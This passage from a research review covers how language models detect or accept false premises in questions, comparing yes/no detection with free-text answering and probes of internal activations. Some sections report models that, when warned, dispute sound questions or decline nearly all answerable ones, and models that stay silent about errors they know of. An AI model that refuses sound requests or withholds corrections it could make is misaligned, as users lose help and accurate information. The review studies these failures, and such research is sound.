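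*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested models on news questions with false premises and found that flagging the error and giving the right answer were partly independent. GPT-5 flagged or corrected the falsehood only 36% of the time and chose the right answer 19% of the time. Another model could "look past" the premise and recover the right answer without challenging it. A grader who requires an explicit objection would fail such a reply, but one who wants the facts might accept it. The study covered only four models, so it can't establish how common either pattern is.

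The answering prompts also differed. Ahn and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, while Daswani and colleagues gave them four, which may have shown them how to correct a false premise. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the version of GPT-3 that flagged nearly everything had to label each question as tricky or not and then explain or answer it. Adding two pairs of examples raised its accuracy from 53% to 75%, because its false-alarm rate fell from about 92% to 38%. Its hit rate also fell, from 98.5% to 88%, so the examples would have appeared harmful in a test without sound questions.

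Simply telling a model to look for errors makes it much more likely to catch a flawed premise. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models with and without such an instruction. Most rarely criticised flawed premises without it, but GPT-4.1 caught 73.2% of them with it and o4-mini caught 74.2%. Such instructions can also make models object to sound questions, as they did on CREPE. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) likewise found that a general warning about false premises made models overcautious when the premises were true.

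### The same facts in both forms

FaultyScience gave the models the same question in each test, while *KG-FPQ* kept the fact the same and varied the question. It took true facts from a database, such as John Lennon's death in New York City, and replaced one name in each. To test detection, it asked, "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", and allowed only "yes" or "no". To test answering, it asked, "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?"

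This task is a plain premise check, with no nested question and no reversed labels. Easier detection here would be consistent with the nesting explanation, which predicts that removing the quoted question helps.

Before testing a false version, the researchers asked the true one ("Did John Lennon die in New York City?") and dropped the fact if the model didn't say "yes". They asked every question three times and took the majority reply. The table gives the results for facts about art, averaged over six ways of choosing the wrong name. The last two columns cover only the facts that passed the first check.

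| Model | Said "yes" to the true version | Said "no" to the false version | Not misled in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65% | 70% | 21% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 89% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 58% | 86% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 80% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 89% | 66% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 90% | 54% | 31% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 56% | 91% | 46% |
| Llama-2-13B | 19% | 95% | 91% |

Every model did better at detection, often by 25 points or more. A model that always said "no" couldn't have produced these results, because none of its facts would have passed the first check. The models must have had some ability to tell the true version from the false one.

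Even so, the figures make detection look easier than it was. Llama-2-13B said "no" to 81% of the *true* versions about art, so its 95% on the false ones is weak evidence that it could tell them apart. The first check also removed every fact that a model could have discussed correctly in free text but failed to confirm with a "yes", and these are some of the cases in which answering might have been easier. Nobody tested the free-text replies on questions with true premises, so it isn't known whether Llama-2-13B corrected 91% of the false premises because it recognised them or because it disputed almost everything.

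The one exception to the usual order was Llama-2-13B on facts about people, where it scored higher in free text (96%) than in detection (94%). The fine-tuned grader was 93% accurate on human-labelled replies, so its errors could easily have produced such a small difference.

*KG-FPQ* also confirms that detection is harder when the wrong name is similar to the right one. Averaged over the eight models, detection accuracy on art was 66% when the wrong name was of the same type as the right one and closely connected to the subject, such as Liverpool as Lennon's place of death. It rose to 86% when the name was of a different type and unconnected, such as the *Mona Lisa* as his place of death. Free-text accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%. Using similar substitutes, as Syn-(QA)² does, therefore reduces detection's advantage, though in *KG-FPQ* detection was still more accurate than free-text answering.

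An earlier, smaller comparison in *Won't Get Fooled Again* led to the same idea. The paper asked five models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and all five answered as though tigers laid eggs. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, four answered correctly. The researchers concluded that models often have the knowledge to reject a premise but don't use it when answering. FalseQA, the dataset they built to test this, consists of questions with errors that people easily recognise, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?"

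After training to detect false premises, the best model, MACAW-11B, reached 86.6% accuracy on new pairs of FalseQA questions, half of them sound. Before training, the same model had challenged about 9% of false premises in its free-text answers, and about 1% of sound ones. These results don't fairly compare the two tasks, because only the first comes from a trained model. But the training also worked when the model had to label the question and then explain the error. At first, this version of the training made the model call 12.6% of ordinary science questions tricky. Mixing some ordinary questions into the training reduced this to 1.4%, while accuracy on FalseQA stayed at about 87%, so a model can learn to object without raising many false alarms.

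### Premises that supply something to work with

GPT-4 tended to do the arithmetic in impossible problems, which suggests that a model is less likely to flag a premise it can use. Madiraju (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*. He took school maths problems and added to each question a premise that the problem didn't support. Some premises supplied a usable number, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". Others were useless for the calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". In both cases, the question asked for a total in dollars, and the problem gave no price.

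When given the useless premise, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total because it had no financial information. When given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

Madiraju also varied whether the premise was about a person in the problem or someone else, with 150 questions for each combination. The table shows the results for people in the problem. A reply could count in both columns if it stated that the question was unanswerable and then answered it anyway.

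| Model | Called unanswerable: useless premise | Called unanswerable: usable premise | Answered: useless premise | Answered: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

For both kinds of person, when the premise was usable, the share of questions that models called unanswerable fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, and the share they answered rose by 9 to 37. All 16 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The share called unanswerable fell for every model, though less for the larger model in each family.

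Madiraju points out that this doesn't show the models failing a check they were asked to make, since the premises were unsupported rather than false and nobody told the models to reject them. Someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may want to know what follows, so $42 is a legitimate answer. A smaller experiment avoids this objection by putting a wrong number into the working of a problem, where the model could check it. Gemma-4-E2B reached the right answer 98% of the time when a figure late in the working was missing, but only 35% of the time when that figure was wrong.

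This might explain some of the conflict between FaultyScience and the 2024 experiment. The question about Jake's cards supplies all the numbers for a calculation, whereas a model that accepts the premise of the question about Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan still has to invent a family connection. That could make a model object even without a warning. Other questions in Syn-(QA)² do offer an easy answer. For example, a model asked when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe can reply with his year of birth, 1749. If an easy answer makes models less likely to object, they should correct fewer false premises when answering questions like this one than when answering questions like the one about Kapoor and Khan, while their detection scores for the two kinds should differ less.

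Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a similar contrast in Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. When the question assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", Minerva accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, Minerva accepted it for one to four, depending on the wording. It also correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises, so it wasn't rejecting everything. But the first wording changed both how the falsehood appeared and what the question asked for, since London has a population whether or not it is the capital of France, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

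Models that don't check premises by themselves can be told to do so before answering, but in one test this made the results worse. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The test used a single prompt on a single small model, so it doesn't show that checking first always fails. Wang and colleagues had a better result with their yes/no step, which at least caught more false premises.

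When Madiraju asked the largest model, Gemma-4-26B, to judge somebody else's solutions, it marked 29% of those with an invented fact as invalid, but only 5% of those with a missing step. When answering, it had been more likely to object to a gap than to an invented fact. The same model can therefore notice different kinds of fault when judging than when answering, although a solution may still be valid if it skips a step that the reader can easily fill in.

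### When each order appears

Whether detection comes out easier depends most clearly on how a study scores it. Detection tends to look easier when only caught errors count, because models are more willing to report errors when asked about them. When false alarms count too, models can score better on answering, as most did on Syn-(QA)².

The kind of error probably matters as well. Models detect false premises best when the error is visible in the question or contradicts a fact they can easily confirm. Much of that advantage disappears when the fact is obscure or the wrong name closely resembles the right one. *KG-FPQ* directly supports the point about similar names, but the evidence about visible errors comes from comparing studies that also differ in their prompts and grading.

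The conditions for answering are nearly the opposite. Models object less when they get no warning and can build an answer on the premise, and strict graders then fail replies that correct the error without pointing it out. Examples of good corrections and a lenient grader should favour answering, but no study has varied either of these while giving both tasks the same questions.

If each FaultyScience question were paired with a version without the fault, running the three prompts on both would show how much of Qwen's 84-point gap comes from recognising faults and how much from a greater tendency to report them. For example, changing the number of club cards Jake takes from 561 to 161 would make the situation possible and keep the arithmetic just as easy.

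## What a model's internal states show that its yes or no does not

A model that gives the wrong label may have missed the false premise, or it may have detected it and failed to report it. Researchers can investigate this by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer computes for every token in the question. If these differ systematically between false-premise questions and sound ones, the model has some information about the premise, whatever it replies. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, by Benedikt Wagner, found such a difference in five models. The activations separated the two kinds of question better than the models' own verdicts did, but the advantage was moderate, and some of it probably comes from training on labelled questions.

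### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers give the model labelled questions and record the activations at one point, often the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They then fit a weight to each number. For a new question with activations *h*, the probe calculates

*P*(false premise) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

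Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activations, and *w* and *b* come from the training. The language model itself doesn't change.

A simpler method subtracts the average activations for sound questions from the average for false-premise ones, which gives a direction. A question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. This involves less fitting than learning a full set of weights, so it may be less likely to pick up chance patterns when each question has more activations than there are training questions.

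If a probe works, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned to compute something that the model never computed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for probes that recovered the correct results of sums with over 90% accuracy. The activations also contain the numbers to be added, so the probes could have learned to add them. This is less of a worry for facts, since no probe could learn who founded Google from a few hundred unrelated questions. But a probe could learn that false-premise questions tend to use certain words.

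### Earlier work on unanswerable questions

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, paired questions with passages that sometimes didn't contain the answer. They tested three models, including Flan-T5-XXL, which later scored about 50% at detecting false premises when given examples. They trained each probe on 800 questions and compared it with the model's own replies, with and without a hint that a question might be unanswerable. The table gives the range of F1 scores for spotting unanswerable questions. The last column gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the size of each test set.

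| Dataset | Plain prompt | Prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

On SQuAD, the models did as well as the probes when given the hint, so their answers could reflect most of what the probes found once the prompt gave them the option of calling a question unanswerable. The scores on Natural Questions were just as good, but calling every question unanswerable would score almost as well. The hint also lowered the models' F1 on answerable questions by about 8% on average.

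Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether one model, Flan-UL2, used this information. They removed the part of its activations that let a linear classifier separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 on SQuAD fell from 50 to 31, so it had been using at least some of the information. The removal also did some other damage, since exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell from 87% to 82%.

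Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, computed candidate directions in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B as differences between average activations. For each model, they chose the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. These directions transferred quite well between datasets that pair questions with passages, but on CREPE they reached an F1 of only 59–62, even after the researchers reset the threshold. The models seem to represent a passage's lack of an answer and a question's false premise in only loosely related ways.

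Adding the direction at full strength made the models decline 97% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95% of the answerable ones. The direction therefore controlled the models' criterion (how readily they declined) but didn't help them choose the right questions to decline.

Larger models have similar directions for some kinds of unanswerable question. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found such a direction in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions such as what cot(−540°) equals, which is undefined. As in the passage tests, the model needs only the prompt and general rules to spot the problem, whereas a question about who founded Google also requires it to recall a particular fact.

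### Real questions with false premises

Wagner took 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE's test set, none longer than 300 characters. He told each model to answer "in a few words" and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. In a separate prompt, he asked whether the question rested on a false premise. Like the grammar studies, this compares asking a model with measuring it, but the measurement here needs training. The table gives AUROC on the half of the questions he held out for testing.

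| Signal | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Asked if it can answer correctly | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Asked if the premise is false | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Word counts, no model | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
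| Difference between averages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The models answered false-premise questions about as confidently as sound ones, so their confidence was nearly useless for detecting false premises. Asking about the premise worked better for four of the models, but both methods trained on CREPE activations did better still. With about 250 test questions of each kind, any one score could be off by about 0.05. The probe's lead of 0.04 to 0.08 over asking these four models could therefore be partly chance, although the probe scored higher in all four. The simpler method's lead of 0.08 to 0.13 is more convincing.

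Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was heavily biased towards calling questions sound. A shifted threshold alone can't explain the weak AUROC scores, because AUROC doesn't change when the bias is the same for every question. A bias that varied between questions, perhaps by topic, could still lower the scores.

Qwen2.5-3B's score of 0.43 means it gave false-premise questions a slightly lower probability of "yes" than sound ones. It may have mixed up the reversed labels, but that would explain little, because flipping its ranking would raise the score only to 0.57.

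### Why the scores on SelfAware are so high

On SelfAware, Wagner's probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. But a classifier given only the words in each question, with no language model, scored 0.87. The unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones, so much of the probes' near-perfect score reflects wording. On CREPE, a classifier using word counts scored only 0.59.

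To test whether the probe detected more than wording, Wagner also asked Gemma-2-2B ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The probe trained on SelfAware separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The two datasets share little wording, so the probes must have picked up something more general, though it was much weaker than one would expect from the score of 0.98.

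Beating word counts is a fairly weak test. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether unfinished answers would turn out correct, and its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-based classifier. But across questions it did not beat a fine-tuned language model that read the same text. CREPE's questions may also contain cues that word counts miss, since Yu and colleagues' classifier did well above chance from the questions alone.

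*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used stricter controls, comparing each probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to activations. Some of these classifiers were also given the question's subject area or expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most three percentage points, which could be due to chance. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer by seven points.

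Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used another helpful control in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers on other models' activations for the same questions. If Llama's activations predicted Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own did, the probe would be detecting something about the question in general. Wagner didn't run this control on CREPE.

### Told to challenge false premises

Wagner also tested whether the probe could help a model correct people. He used 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, none of them from the probe's training data. Under the ordinary prompt, neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B explicitly disputed any premise. This result overstates how readily the models go along with errors, because the prompt asked for a few words, and Wagner cut replies off after 24 tokens and counted only set forms of denial as objections.

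The instruction to point out false assumptions made both models object to sound questions too. In another condition, the model got this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious. The table compares this with giving the instruction for a random 35% of questions.

| When the model got the instruction | Llama: false premises disputed | Llama: sound questions disputed | Qwen: false premises disputed | Qwen: sound questions disputed |
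|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| For a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| For the 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe made the objections more selective but left more than half of the false premises undisputed. The share of objections aimed at false-premise questions rose from 56% to 75% for Llama and from 49% to 72% for Qwen. If only 13% of questions had false premises, as in the WildChat sample, Llama's share would rise from about 16% to 31%. These figures don't support Wagner's claim that the probe roughly tripled the precision of the objections, if precision means this share.

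Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. A more informative comparison would have been to give the instruction when the model's own answer to the premise question suggested a false premise. Llama's answers scored 0.65 and the probe scored 0.73, so the probe would probably still have had an advantage, but a smaller one.

A model can object to a question that contains a false premise and still get the correction wrong. Wagner compared the replies with CREPE's reference corrections, using a model that judges whether one text supports another. When Llama always got the instruction, it explicitly objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but only 53% of those objections passed this check, or 39% of all the questions with false premises. The checker may have missed some good paraphrases, but Llama still seems to have been lucky in many cases, objecting to a question that did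 contain an error without identifying the error.

Newer models can show the same trade-off. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models pairs of engineering problems, one consistent and one changed so that the situation it described couldn't exist. When the models were offered "flawed" as a verdict, with space for the type of defect and a reason, three of four rejected more of the impossible problems, and three of four solved fewer of the consistent ones.

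### Information that a model doesn't use

A direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to change its activations and see what happens to the reply. Unlike Wagner, Davide and Collovà did this, using Minerva-7B, the model that accepted most falsehoods when a question took them for granted. Their probe separated true from false statements with 77% accuracy about a third of the way through the model. Erasing the probe's direction corrected none of the wrong answers, while erasing the direction associated with the false answer's own word, such as the wrong capital, corrected 11 of 25.

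They conclude that the model doesn't use the information the probe found. But the fact that erasing this information restored no answers is weak evidence, because there is little reason to expect a model to become more truthful when it loses information about truth. A better test would be to strengthen the direction, or to check whether erasing it spoiled answers that had been right. The 11 restored answers are more informative, because they show that the model could still produce the truth once the competing word was weaker.

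Much larger models also fail to correct errors that they can correct in other circumstances. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, both alone and as part of a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10% when they were part of a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The task prompts discouraged unsolicited comments, so some of the drop came from models following instructions. But missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the models corrected the same claims when they were presented alone.

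Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B's activations at the false claim were almost identical in both settings. They take this to mean that the model registers the error each time. But the similarity shows only that the task didn't change how the model processed the claim, and activations at a true claim might be just as similar. The model's earlier corrections are better evidence that it had the knowledge.

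### Poor reporting or missing knowledge

The CREPE scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the detection problem lies in reporting. If *A* is the AUROC, a model's shortfall when asked is 1 − *A*<sub>asked</sub>. The share that better reporting could remove is

(*A*<sub>internal</sub> − *A*<sub>asked</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>asked</sub>)

For Qwen2.5-7B, using the difference between averages, this is (0.77 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 36%. The table gives the result for all three ways of reading the activations.

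| Model | Probe trained on SelfAware | Probe trained on CREPE | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −3% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 19% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 12% | 33% |

For every model except Qwen2.5-3B, reporting accounts for at most about a third of the shortfall. That estimate depends on the probe's training data. The probes in the last two columns were trained on hundreds of labelled CREPE questions, while the models got no examples. Those labels can teach a probe what CREPE's annotators count as a false premise, including broad cases such as the cement blocks. The probe trained on SelfAware had no CREPE labels, and for four of the five models it did hardly better than asking the model. But it had learned about a different kind of unanswerable question, so its scores may understate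 what the activations contain. A fairer comparison would put labelled CREPE questions in the model's prompt.

AUROC doesn't count errors caused by a badly placed threshold, which are also a reporting problem. Qwen2.5-7B labeled most questions sound, so its balanced accuracy was probably not far above 50%. Under the equal-spread assumption, the best threshold would raise it to about 60%, and reading the model's activations would raise it to about 70%. By this estimate, reporting problems explain up to 20 of the roughly 50 points between the model's balanced accuracy and a perfect score, and the threshold accounts for half of that share.

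Missing knowledge doesn't account for all of the other 30 points. Annotators disagree about many CREPE questions, so no method could reach 100%, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. A false premise that links two familiar things could therefore produce internal states much like those for a true one.

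A model may also have a fact but fail to apply it to the question. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) traced some false-premise errors to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. These heads focused on nearby words and did not connect the subject with the false object. The activations might then never represent the conflict, so a probe would not detect it, even though the model could state the fact if asked directly.

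These estimates apply to models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answering everyday questions from Reddit. Missing facts probably explain a smaller share of GPT-4's shortfall in 2024, because it answered single-hop questions well.
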